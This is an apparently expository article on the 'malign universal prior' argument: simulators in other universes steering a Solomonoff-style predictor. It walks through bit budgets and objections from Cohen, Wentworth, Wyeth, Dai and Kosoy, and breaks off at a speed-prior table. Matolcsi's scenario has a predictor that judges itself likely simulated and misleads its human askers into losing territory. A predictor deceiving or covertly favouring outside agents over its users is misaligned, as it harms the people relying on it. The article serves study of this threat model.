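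A switch of this kind usually makes a hypothesis longer. In the earlier example, "1,000 ones, then zeros" took 15 bits more than "all ones" because the program had to describe the switch. The simulators' program avoids most of that extra length, as Xu explains, because it describes only a universe and a rule for reading bits, and the inhabitants decide when to deceive. Until they do, their program makes the same predictions as the intended hypothesis, so under Bayes' rule no amount of data changes the odds between the two.

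### Aiming at the decisions that matter

Simulators that can print a chosen sequence must still choose the right one from the vast number that a camera somewhere might record. If they chose at random among all the places where a sensor could be, picking out this particular camera would take about as many bits as specifying its location. They have an advantage only if they can leave most of those places out of the search.

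*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's description of how the simulators would choose what to print. They look through the universes they care about for places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They are most interested in people whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the simulators' own universe, because those people are the easiest to influence. They then pick one of these places at random, with more important places more likely to be picked, and print what they expect the person there to observe.

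Suppose two identical cameras stand side by side, and a government relies on one of them while nobody looks at the other. Specifying either camera's location takes practically the same number of bits, because nothing in the laws of physics marks one as important. The simulators ignore the unused camera and put all their effort into the one the government relies on. If only one place in a quadrillion provides data for an important decision, ignoring the rest saves them about 50 bits.

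This restriction, called the anthropic update, means conditioning on the fact that the data stream is being fed to a reasoner for an important decision. The universal prior doesn't make this update, because it is observer-centred. Cole Wyeth (2025), Hutter's co-author on the paper about AIXI's embeddedness failures, notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that under the universal prior, the observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a random dust cloud. He had previously rejected Christiano's argument, and this point helped persuade him to take it more seriously.

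### The distribution q and its average score

Christiano defines a distribution, q, over the data streams that people feed to the universal prior when they make important decisions. Suppose each use i of the prior has an importance v<sub>i</sub>, and that these importances have a finite total. For a string x of a given length,

q(x) = (the sum of v<sub>i</sub> over all uses whose data begin with x) / (the sum of v<sub>i</sub> over all uses).

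A decision that matters ten times as much therefore counts ten times as much. This is importance weighting.

No distribution predicts these streams better than q on average. To see why, score another distribution r by its log loss, as before. On the string x, r loses −log<sub>2</sub> r(x) bits and q loses −log<sub>2</sub> q(x) bits. If we average over all the strings of a given length with the weights q(x), the extra loss from using r is

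the sum of q(x) × log<sub>2</sub> [q(x) / r(x)].

This can't be negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so q(x) × ln [r(x) / q(x)] is at most r(x) − q(x). The sum of r(x) − q(x) over all strings to which q gives positive probability is at most zero, because the values of q sum to one and those of r sum to at most one. Changing the sign and converting to bits gives the result. The result also holds for the universal prior, even before rescaling.

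A small example has only three possible streams. The table compares q with two predictors, one that gives all three streams equal probability and one that gives stream A a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each.

| Stream | q | Loss with q | Loss with equal probabilities | Loss with 0.98 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.03 bits |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
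| C | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Weighted average | | 1.50 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.34 bits |

Suppose the simulators know q and print streams with exactly these probabilities. The odds of their hypothesis against any fixed rival will then, on average, rise or stay the same as data arrive. Christiano concludes that the logarithm of their share of the universal prior, averaged over all the prior's important uses, can only grow.

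The average doesn't show how the hypotheses compare on the one stream that matters to a given user. If the true stream is A, a hypothesis that predicts A with certainty loses nothing, while q loses one bit. Streams B and C also have intended hypotheses that predict them perfectly, but no single hypothesis can be certain of all three. To predict a particular stream perfectly, a program has to specify which stream it is, and for a camera, most of the bits in that specification give its location. The simulators don't need this specification, but they lose −log<sub>2</sub> q(x) bits by spreading their predictions over all the important streams. Whether they win therefore depends on which number of bits is larger.

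### A budget in bits

The following numbers for one camera are invented, and are smaller than those in the earlier example. The intended hypothesis needs 60 bits for the laws of physics, including the starting conditions, and 180 bits for the camera's location. The simulator hypothesis needs 30 bits for simulators to exist and try to control the predictions, and 150 bits for them to target this data stream rather than another important one.

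| | Intended hypothesis | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics, or simulators who exist and try | 60 | 30 |
| Location, or hitting this stream | 180 | 150 |
| Total | 240 | 180 |

The simulators are ahead by 60 bits, so the odds in their favour are about 10<sup>18</sup> to 1. A person using the universal prior would give almost no weight to the true account of the camera's data.

The 30 bits are in line with Christiano's estimate. He thought that, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting, the simulators' total share of the prior might well exceed one in a million (20 bits) or one in a billion (30 bits), which he called "an absurdly high number". But that estimate covers only simulators who exist and try, and doesn't include the bits they need to target a particular stream.

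The 150-bit figure assumes that the simulators save 90 bits through the anthropic update, by aiming at important decisions. If they chose universes and locations just as the universal prior does, they would need 240 bits to hit this stream, as many as the entire intended hypothesis takes. Their total would be 270 bits, and they would lose by 30. If the anthropic update saved them only 10 bits, they would need 230 to hit the stream, for a total of 260. The intended hypothesis would then be ahead by 20 bits, and the simulators would have only about a millionth of the posterior.

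The two sides are level when the update saves 30 bits, which equals the penalty for requiring that simulators exist and try. If one place in a quadrillion matters, the update saves 50 bits and the simulators win by 20. If we instead use Xu's estimate of 128 bits for a universe with life in it and add the 150 bits for hitting the stream, the simulators' total is 278 bits, and the intended hypothesis wins by 38 bits even if the inhabitants are certain to try. Nobody knows the true value of any of these numbers, and a difference of a few dozen bits is enough to change the outcome.

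A win for the simulators would not contradict the regret theorem. Before the important decision, the universal prior has given the observed data a probability of about 2<sup>−180</sup>, nearly all of it from the simulators, so the predictor has lost about 180 bits. Suppose the simulators then all print a 0 when the camera records a 1. Only the intended hypothesis survives, with weight 2<sup>−240</sup>, and the predictor loses another 60 bits on this prediction. Its total loss is 240 bits, which equals the theorem's bound for a hypothesis of that weight. If simulators with a tenth of the total weight had continued to predict accurately, the true bit would have had a probability of about one tenth, and the loss on this prediction would have been only 3.3 bits.

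Christiano thinks there is little room for other hypotheses to compete with these two. If simulators take only a few tens of bits to specify, a competitor has to be about as short and also make the anthropic update. A program without any agents in it might make that update directly, but it would need a description of the universal prior and of what makes a decision important. Christiano expects describing the prior alone to take more bits than specifying a universe in which agents evolve. Others have proposed building the update into the prior.

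### How large the saving might be

Xu starts his estimate of the saving from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that simulators can't predict better than everyone else in all possible worlds. But they can give up accuracy in worlds they don't care about, such as worlds without life, and use the probability they save for worlds they do care about. The most attractive targets use a universal machine on which the simulators' own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which would save 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, which would save another ten bits.

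Christiano gave "one in a million or one in a billion" as the simulators' share of the universal prior before any data arrive. Xu uses the same two numbers for the fraction of universes worth aiming at. In the budget above, a saving of 30 to 40 bits would put the simulators zero to ten bits ahead of the intended hypothesis. Xu's two guesses leave out the places where nobody is making a decision, and counting those would increase the saving.

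Xu also argues that specifying a universe with simulators might take 10 to 1,000 bytes, far less than the information in the observations. By the time someone makes an important decision with the universal prior, the data would have to show that they live in a world with observers, that they use the universal prior, which version they use, and what they are deciding. He estimates that this takes a million bytes or more. If so, any program that fits the data must be very long, and the bits that specify the simulators' universe would be a tiny part of it.

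But a record can be longer than the shortest program that prints it. The earlier estimate for a camera worn by someone on Earth put the intended hypothesis at about 18,000 bits, or 2,300 bytes, excluding any chance events. The simulators' hypothesis has to take fewer bits than that, and specifying a universe near the top of Xu's range would already take almost half that many.

### A real planet and its simulated copies

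In 2025, Wei Dai gave a version of the argument that doesn't require the simulators' universe to be simpler than ours. He was replying to *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, which Wyeth had published that January, before he changed his mind. Wyeth called the universe where someone uses the universal prior Predictoria, and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wyeth objected that believing in Adversaria only makes a hypothesis longer, unless it helps explain the observations.

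Dai supposes that the two universes have the same laws, with no chance events, but may have different starting conditions. A civilisation in Adversaria has colonised its universe and builds a trillion copies of a planet in Predictoria. For simplicity he makes them full-sized physical reconstructions, with hidden microscopic machines that can change crucial events. The shortest programs for the real planet and for one of the copies then have three corresponding parts:

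| Real planet | One copy |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The same laws |
| Predictoria's starting conditions | Adversaria's starting conditions |
| Location of the planet | Location of the copy |

If the starting conditions of Adversaria are about as simple as those of Predictoria, and a copy is about as easy to locate as the real planet, the two programs have about the same length. The program for the copy doesn't have to describe the reconstruction or the hidden machines, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. Each copy therefore has about as much weight as the original, and a trillion copies together have about a trillion times as much, or about 40 bits more.

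Extra copies don't always add weight, because the bits needed to pick one out can cancel their effect, as might happen with the 91 uploads in the earlier example. Each of Dai's copies does add weight because it is as large as a planet, and a code that locates planets by their position in space needs about as many bits to locate a copy as to locate any other planet. If all trillion copies ran inside one computer and we had to pick one out by number, the 40 extra bits needed could cancel the advantage.

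Dai's argument also depends on enough civilisations becoming simulators. If only one in a thousand did, the advantage would fall from 40 bits to 30. If fewer than one in a trillion did, the real planets would outweigh the copies. He assumes that advanced civilisations are fairly likely to build such simulations, and that the number of copies more than makes up for the civilisations that don't.

On these assumptions, a predictor in Predictoria should always expect the known laws of physics to fail, perhaps in different ways because different simulators want different things. Dai argues that this expectation would not fade as years passed and nothing happened, because the simulators can stop a copy some time after interfering with it and use its resources for a new copy that matches everything people in Predictoria have observed so far. The copies' total weight would then not fall relative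 to the real planet's.

Christiano's simulators write a message where a short rule will find it, whereas Dai's build a copy of the camera that the program reads in the usual way. Dai's version therefore saves no bits on reading the signal, and its advantage comes from the number of copies. It also assumes shared laws, which removes one of the sources of extra bits that concerned Wyeth. He considered what happens if Adversaria has its own laws, and concluded that the question was then roughly whether those laws take more bits to specify than the location of our planet, or of the predictor on it. Simulators save most of the bits for that location because they care only about planets with decision-makers. Wyeth couldn't tell which took more bits, but argued that the laws of Adversaria couldn't take many more. Once we have specified a universe full of intelligent life, describing intelligence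 should take few additional bits, and that description helps to pick out our planet. He found no obvious logical flaw in the argument, though he still guessed that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

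## Objections to the simulation argument, 2018 to 2025

Christiano's simulators can influence a prediction only if they can tell how a program will turn their universe into printed bits, and critics soon doubted that they could. GreaterWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on variations of his argument from June 2018 to April 2025. The debate is about what the simulators could know, whether they would try to influence predictions, whether they could do so despite the theorems that limit the universal prior's errors, and how much would have to be true of their universe for his argument to work.

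### Aiming at a tape nobody can see

In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that simulators cannot aim at the output. He pictured each program as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on its work tapes and writes results on an output tape. An inhabited universe is a pattern on the work tapes. The machine never reads its output tape, so the output has no effect on the work tapes. Its inhabitants therefore could not find out by experiment what the machine has printed, or which events made it print.

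The printing rules are also independent of the laws of physics. Cohen's example is a machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes, each showing a 0 or a 1, so it can be in 80 situations. In each one it prints a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are therefore 3<sup>80</sup> possible sets of printing rules, all compatible with the same physics, and specifying one takes about 127 bits. Inhabitants who understood their physics perfectly would still have no reason to favour one set over another. Cohen concluded that a special-looking place, such as the cell where the universe began, is no more likely than any other to control the output.

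Effort and intelligence would not help simulators guess the true rule. If the rule comes from a known distribution, no method of guessing has a better average log score than that distribution, for the same reason that no predictor beats q on average. Simulators who pick one of 3<sup>80</sup> equally likely sets of rules will be right about once in 10<sup>38</sup> attempts.

Christiano accepted the calculation but thought Cohen was holding the simulators to the wrong standard. The intended hypothesis also needs a printing rule, one that reads an ordinary camera, and the simulators only need to guess a rule more probable than that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one printing rule in 2<sup>60</sup> reads the most energetic events in a universe, and one in 2<sup>100</sup> reads a given camera. Simulators who put their message into the most energetic events will be wrong about almost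 every program. But if the two universes are equally simple, the programs that print the message have 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) times the weight of those that print the camera's record.

Christiano also rejected the idea that the simulators live in one machine and have to guess which one. The same universe appears in infinitely many programs that differ only in their printing rules, and anything its inhabitants do changes what many of those programs print, so they can use many channels at once. For example, they could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, send out photons of unprecedented energy and build a quadrillion cameras. Only a tiny fraction of the programs would need to print their message.

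The simulators also can't accidentally strengthen the opposite prediction by using the wrong code. Suppose the camera's record so far is 0110, and the simulators want people to expect a 1 next. They send 01101 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the other way round prints 10010. Its first bit contradicts the record, so the program is ruled out and adds no weight to the prediction of a 0.

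Cohen had another reason to doubt that simple places make good channels. A program with a large share of the posterior should be one of the shortest that print the data. What happens in a simple place could be printed by a much shorter program than one that simulates the whole universe, so the simulation's output probably depends on the most complicated things in that universe. To control those, the inhabitants would have to reshape a whole society. This seems right for places that the inhabitants leave alone. But once they write a long message in a simple place, a program can reproduce that place only by simulating them or containing the message.

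He conceded that the inhabitants have some control. Writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe makes that string more likely to appear in the output, because the output tends to have a short description in terms of the universe. He thought this control was too weak and imprecise to be much use. His argument about the hidden tape therefore doesn't show that influence is impossible, and the later dispute was about how many bits it would require.

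### Whether the gamble makes sense

Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would behave as Christiano described. He imagined a choice between a slot machine that always pays 0.9 and one that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nobody tosses a coin and then, if it lands heads, plays the second machine as though it were certain to pay 1. Yet Christiano's simulators seem to do something similar when they guess a printing rule and act as though the guess were true. They seem to do it again when they care only slightly about other universes but decide, with a probability of 1 per cent, to act on that concern. Christiano counts a few bits of complexity for each step. Cohen replied that if every step overrides reasonable behaviour, the agents' goals explain very little of what they do.

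He compared the second step to shopping. If you don't think a pair of shoes is worth $100, paying $1 for a 1 per cent chance of getting it is no better. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to effort. As in his earlier example, simulators who are far ahead can halve their probability of trying and keep almost all of their share, as if $50 bought a nearly certain chance of getting the shoes. But if full effort would only bring them level with the intended hypothesis, halving it would reduce their share from a half to a third.

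Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about what the simulators would think was happening to them. Cohen supposed they would believe that someone was keeping their universe running because its output matched real data. They would then expect a false bit to end their world, so most of them would oppose any attempt at deception. Christiano replied that nobody runs all these programs. He argued that people who use the universal prior would have to reason about what it contains, so the simulators are something those people reason about, and there is no simulation to switch off.

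This reply requires the simulators to believe that their choices make a difference to people who are merely reasoning about them, and theories of rational decision disagree about whether that is a good reason to act. Christiano accepted that the argument loses bits if few civilisations think this way, and fails if none do. In the version he considered most robust, the people using the prior simulate the early history of such civilisations to find out whether those civilisations commit to the plan. A commitment would then influence those people's beliefs through ordinary cause and effect. He still named the simulators' motivation as his main uncertainty.

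Near the end of the exchange, Cohen estimated how many bits each part of the story needs, leaving aside the cost of getting beyond trivial programs:

| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| The program has not started printing before they are ready | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate data streams used for important decisions | 15 |
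| They decide to deceive at some point | 5 |
| Total | 96 |

The last two rows imply that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt the deception. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also suggested that a program could search its universe for a pattern that only deliberate effort would produce, and Cohen then lowered his figure from 40 bits to about 25.

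That change would reverse the outcome of the invented budget from the last section. There, the intended hypothesis took 240 bits, while the simulators needed 30 bits to exist and try, and 150 to hit the right data stream. With Cohen's 96 bits in place of the 30, the simulators need 246 in total and lose by six. With his revised figure, they need 231 and win by nine. Cohen was very unsure about the 40 bits and could imagine another hour of thought moving the figure anywhere from 18 to 150. Neither of them could measure these quantities, so the exchange didn't settle whether the simulators would win. Cohen also objected that a short program might make the anthropic update directly, without any agents.

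### Competition between simulators

X4vier's June 2018 post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* questioned whether the simulators' effort would be worthwhile. They would have to study vast numbers of universes to find the important decisions. Many other civilisations with opposing aims would be competing to influence the same predictions, so each could expect very little influence.

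Christiano replied that competition between civilisations can't protect the prior from manipulation. If few civilisations try to influence it, its predictions are mostly unmanipulated and a newcomer could gain a great deal by trying. If so many try that a newcomer would gain almost nothing, simulators already control the predictions. Civilisations would therefore keep joining until it stopped being worthwhile, and by then simulators would have most of the prior's weight. X4vier accepted this argument.

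The reply depends on the benefits to the first few civilisations outweighing the resources they used. Christiano admitted that this might fail if reproducing the data required an exact simulation of another planet's history, which could take enormous resources. The simulators might then settle for imperfect imitations, which real data would rule out. But this would do little to reassure people who could only reason about the universal prior, because they couldn't tell an exact imitation from an imperfect one.

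Competition also affects how the simulators would use their influence. If half of them want people to expect a 1 and the other half want a 0, the prediction may be useless to everyone. Christiano expected them to avoid this by agreeing on a compromise and acting on it together, though he knew few people shared his confidence in such agreements.

### The guarantee of convergence

Solomonoff's error bound suggests a more general objection. If the data come from a computable source, the universal prior's total expected error is finite, so simulators can't keep distorting its predictions forever. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this case in a review of Xu's 2020 post on the online forum LessWrong. Xu had suggested that simulators could accept bad predictions in worlds they don't care about. Wentworth pointed out that this doesn't help them in the worlds they do care about. With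 enough data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so simulators that keep distorting its predictions there eventually lose their influence. He concluded that the problem must disappear if people supply enough data before asking for any predictions, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

A theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* strengthens his case. By this theorem, the universal prior "merges strongly" with every computable source, meaning that, with probability one, its probabilities for all future events approach the correct ones, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. Strong merging implies that any suspicion that simulators will interfere some day must eventually fade, which convergence on the next bit alone would not guarantee.

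When the source is deterministic, every hypothesis that will ever contradict the data does so at some definite point. The total weight of these hypotheses is finite, so the weight of those that haven't yet done so shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The intended hypothesis never contradicts the data, so it keeps its original weight.

The important decision may come long before that happens. In the invented budget, the simulators started 60 bits ahead. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of them lie at each important decision, and that every lie is exposed. Each lie reduces their weight by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, so they could control about six decisions before the intended hypothesis caught up. If the first decision were irreversible, they would need only one. Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* had the same dispute. One relied on the error bounds.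 Another answered that a hypothesis with its own goals can stay well within them and choose when to make its mistake, and thought an explanation of why the bounds exclude such hypotheses might be worth $400.

Whether collecting more data first helps depends on whether the data reveal when people will ask their question. If a camera's record would be the same no matter when they decided to ask, the simulators have to guess the time. They can't put much weight on every possible time, so a long enough delay must help. If the camera is in the room where people are preparing the decision, the simulators can watch for it. Each possible delay then produces a different record with its own intended hypothesis. The theorem guarantees convergence for each record separately, but it doesn't give a waiting time that works for all of them.

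Christiano replied to Wentworth that people never find out the right answer to some important questions, and the error bounds cover only predictions of bits that arrive. Suppose a government asks what would happen if it adopted a certain policy, receives a frightening answer and drops the policy. No data arrive to show that the answer was false, so the simulators lose no weight and can do the same again next year, without being bound by the six-decision limit.

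Wentworth agreed that feedback was closer to the central issue than his own explanation. He thought people needed to be able to tell which answer is right, because they could then train the predictor on similar questions in advance. Christiano added that they must also know which questions to include. If they overlook the kind of question that the simulators are waiting for, the first one could be catastrophic.

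Wentworth's objection therefore works well for predictions like weather forecasts, which people can check daily and where they can tolerate occasional errors. It offers much less protection in the sealed room case, where people act on the prediction a year before they can check it.

### Predictions that change the data

The guarantee also requires a computable source, and Wentworth himself stressed how easily this condition fails. The universal prior isn't computable, so a world whose events depend on its exact predictions needn't be computable either. In his most extreme example, somebody uses a copy of the predictor to learn what the original will predict, then makes the opposite happen. This is Putnam's construction applied to the universal prior, and any simple program that happens to get the sequence right will do better than the predictor.

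Milder cases don't need an opponent. If a widely trusted predictor forecasts that a sound bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The simulators behind the forecast would then have changed events without making an error, so they would keep all their weight and might even gain some from hypotheses that predicted the bank would survive.

AIXI is a standard example of an agent whose actions affect all its later data. One guarantee proposed for such an agent is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the guarantee is worth little. If two policies ever act differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse, so neither policy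 does at least as well as the other in every environment. An agent that obeyed simulators would therefore be Pareto optimal too. Wyeth and Hutter found that predicting actions and percepts together doesn't restore the usual guarantee either.

The universal prior was already known to work poorly in worlds that contain the reasoner. Wentworth inferred that the simulators are a symptom of this problem, which researchers had to fix anyway, and he expected a theory that fixed it to remove the simulators too. Christiano doubted this, because he thought that a predictor with a reflective oracle would face the same simulators, and so would someone in a computable world who used ordinary mathematics to estimate what the universal prior predicts. The example of the abandoned policy supports him on this point. The simulators succeed there because there is no answer to check, and a better theory of reasoners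 inside the world would not supply one.

### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth's original objection was different, and assumed that the universal prior is a correct way to reason about evidence. If the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners might interfere, then perhaps we should too, and calling this an attack would be misleading. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he gave up this view at a 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly because of a conversation with the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

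Eisenstat convinced him that the prior has a flaw that doesn't depend on simulators. We know that anything reasoning about our universe from within is part of that universe, but this knowledge isn't built into the universal prior. Someone who really used the prior should therefore be astonished to find that their data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. In the earlier example, the simulators saved 50 bits by ignoring places where nobody is making a decision. The intended hypothesis needs those 50 bits to encode a fact that we would take for granted.

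Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. A person who thinks of their mind as separate from the world might wonder why they are a thinking being and not a rock. One possible answer is that a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in them. They would then need to find out what He wants, because He might otherwise overturn the natural order to punish them. Wyeth summarizes the argument as "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes attempted something similar.

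Wyeth used to think that Occam's razor would rule out both God and the simulators. He now thinks the universal prior gives such arguments more weight than we would, because it wrongly treats the fact that the observer is a thinker as surprising. Most of us see nothing to explain in that fact, since a rock couldn't ask the question. A reasoner who agreed would no longer need the 50 bits to account for it, and the simulators would lose much of their advantage.

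### What the simulators' universe would need

Even with this advantage, Adversaria, the simulators' universe, has to meet many conditions. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without special instructions. If the program had to include a description of intelligence, it could use that description to find the predictor in Predictoria without Adversaria. The inhabitants must have enough computing power to simulate other universes, and they must care a great deal about influencing them, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.

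Life must also evolve fairly early, a condition that Wyeth credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Picking out an arbitrary second around 10<sup>100</sup> seconds after the beginning takes about 332 bits, compared with 59 for a second in the first 13.8 billion years. Simulators who only send a message can avoid most of the extra bits by starting at a round number, as Christiano suggested. The simulators in Dai's version would find this harder, because their program has to locate a copy of a planet at a particular time. A trillion copies would save only 40 of the 273 extra bits. Saving the rest would take vastly more copies, spread over much of that span of time.

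If there are several Adversarias, they may also have to coordinate, and Wyeth is less confident than Christiano that they could. To work out what the others will do, they would need to know how much weight each has in the universal prior, which no device in a computable universe can calculate. Wyeth acknowledges that coordination may not be essential, since they might share enough values to push predictions in roughly the same direction without it.

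Predictoria has to meet conditions too. It should be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to work out, at least roughly, what Adversaria wants, or Adversaria couldn't influence them. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* bases a separate objection on similar doubts about what each side can compute.

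None of these conditions alone would eliminate the simulators' advantage, because a condition that holds in one universe in ten reduces it by only 3.3 bits. If the conditions on computing power, motivation and coordination each held in one universe in ten, together they would reduce it by about ten bits. The simulators would still be ahead if they started with an advantage of 60 bits, but not if they started with nine, as in Cohen's revised estimate.

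### Whether the threat fades

Wyeth's last argument is that the simulators' influence should decline with time. A full description of a simulated Predictoria has to specify when Adversaria interferes. Wyeth combines all the possible moments into one hypothesis, that we are in a simulation which may depart from the known laws of physics after any pivotal moment. He takes pivotal moments to be ones that Adversaria cares about and that have short descriptions.

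Such moments must become rare, because there are fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> strings of 20 bits or less, so at most about 2.1 million moments can have descriptions that short. If we count in seconds, they could make up 7 per cent of the first year but less than 0.07 per cent of the first century. Each time a pivotal moment passes and nothing strange happens, the simulation hypothesis loses some weight. Wyeth concludes that people in Predictoria should eventually learn that they aren't in a simulation of this kind.

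Dai had argued that simulators could prevent this by continually replacing their copies of the planet. Strong merging shows that this can't work forever, at least if Predictoria is computable and the predictor doesn't affect its own data. The copies have a finite total weight, and the share held by those that will depart from the real record after a given date shrinks as that date gets later. But the theorem doesn't establish whether this decline takes a year or a trillion years.

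Wyeth accepts that his own argument has the same weakness. The number of bits needed to specify a moment grows slowly, by only about ten between the first year and the first thousand years, so fear of Adversaria could influence people for a long time, especially around important moments. Christiano's simulators wait only for a few decisions that matter a great deal, and the counting argument allows a few exceptions in any century.

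The decline also depends on people seeing that nothing happens. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. If simulators seem to offer a reward for obedience, an agent that obeys and receives nothing has evidence against the promise. But if they seem to threaten a disaster for disobedience, an agent that obeys never finds out whether the threat was real, like the earlier agent that never pulled the right-hand lever.

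## Whether priors that could actually be used inherit the problem

No computer can calculate the universal prior's predictions exactly, so a real predictor would have to base its decisions on an approximation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* leaves open whether the argument about simulators applies to such approximations. The belief in simulators may arise only because the universal prior ignores running time, or it may arise under any prior good enough to be useful. The known theorems about computable priors deal only with prediction errors, so both answers depend partly on conjecture.

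### Kosoy's three conditions

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks that useful priors can inherit the problem. She considers a predictor vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, has an observer-centred prior, and can reason well enough to study which universes are possible and what their inhabitants would do. A predictor could meet all three conditions without using the universal prior.

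In AXRP's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explained how the first two work together. An observer-centred hypothesis has to include a rule for reading one particular camera, and a bias towards simple explanations favours simulators who make their signal easier to read, as in Christiano's argument. She supposed, for illustration, that an easier signal might save them 100 bits.

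The third condition replaces unlimited computing power. A real predictor could never simulate other universes in detail, but Kosoy thinks rough statistics would be enough, such as which simple laws tend to produce life and what the resulting civilisations tend to want. A weak predictor would be protected because it couldn't work these out, but she considers it dangerous to rely on this, since the protection would disappear as the predictor improved. She proposes giving up the observer-centred prior instead.

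Kosoy argues that every powerful agent needs a bias towards simple explanations, so speed priors and neural networks can be vulnerable too. The no-free-lunch results prove only that a useful predictor needs some bias, and "simple" can mean different things in different languages. We therefore have to check separately whether each prior makes simulators simple. Kosoy didn't offer a formal model of a limited predictor that comes to believe in simulators, so her general claim is a conjecture.

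One reader asked whether Kosoy would come to believe in the simulators herself if she studied possible universes for long enough. If she wouldn't, it is hard to see why an equally capable machine would. She replied that the answer depends on who is asking, because simulators have a reason to imitate what a powerful AI system observes but much less reason to imitate the experience of someone with no influence. The machine and its users could therefore know the same facts about physics and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

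A practical agent might do better than the ideal in one respect. Kosoy suggested in the interview that some observer-centred agents could learn to model themselves as part of the world, using a hypothesis that refers to their own program. AIXI can't do this because it is incomputable and so has no finite program to refer to. Kosoy was unsure how much this ability would help.

### A predictor that counts its copies

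David Matolcsi (2024) gives a second argument that usable priors inherit the problem, without mentioning short programs, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent predictor that always answers honestly. During a territorial dispute with aliens, people ask it whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and they ask the same about giving in. Humanity would probably win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war seems more likely to earn the president's approval.

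But the predictor also considers an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that simulated minds may greatly outnumber real ones. A simulation that contains only the predictor and its inputs would take little computing power. Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand runs such simulations, but each of those runs a million. If every civilisation faces one real decision of this kind, there are 1,000 simulated decisions for each real one. A predictor that counts every copy equally then assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to being in a simulation.

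The predictor next estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, and infers that simulators probably want predictors like itself to favour the aliens. Simulators can arrange this by showing a simulated predictor a president who approves if the humans give in and disapproves if they fight. The predictor therefore answers that giving in is more likely to lead to approval, but the people who asked are not in a simulation, and they lose the territory by giving in.

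The 99.9 per cent is calculated from a guess at the number of copies and the rule that each copy counts equally. That rule is disputed, as Dai's example of the uploaded scientist showed. The argument also applies only to a predictor that reasons about where it is. A program that forecasts rain from air pressure never does this, so Matolcsi's argument needs something like Kosoy's third condition.

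Matolcsi thinks that Christiano's argument is otherwise the same as his own. Counting copies gives no answer in an infinite universe, but the universal prior is one way to weight them. With that weighting, Christiano's simulators may need only one simulation, if they run it in a place with a very short description. Matolcsi thinks it doesn't matter whether life can evolve in a very simple universe, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. Nor does he think anyone has to be able to compute the universal prior, since the predictor would need only reasonable guesses about the simulators.

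Matolcsi also describes the disagreement that worries Kosoy. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his whole life in detail just to mislead a predictor. The predictor agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but all it has observed of him is one sentence. Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability without weighting each situation by its importance, and he bases his remedy on that weighting. He doubts that any of this will matter in the real world, at least in the medium term.

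### Charging for running time

Christiano's simulators need an enormous amount of computation, and a speed prior penalises their program for it, while the universal prior doesn't. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based his version of the speed prior on a postulate in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

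His definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length l ≤ i gets 2<sup>i−l</sup> steps. A ten-bit program therefore gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. If a program of length l prints x in phase i, it adds 2<sup>−i</sup> × 2<sup>−l</sup> to the probability of x. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares this to a monkey that must type a maximum running time before it types a program. A program that doesn't finish within that time produces nothing.

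Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. A program's cost in bits is its length plus the base-two logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time costs one bit. They showed that Schmidhuber's version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the same formula with the length counted twice.

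We can apply their variant to the earlier invented budget, in which the intended hypothesis took 240 bits and the simulators 180. We also invent the running times below and a third hypothesis, which models only the camera's surroundings.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Steps | Bits for running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
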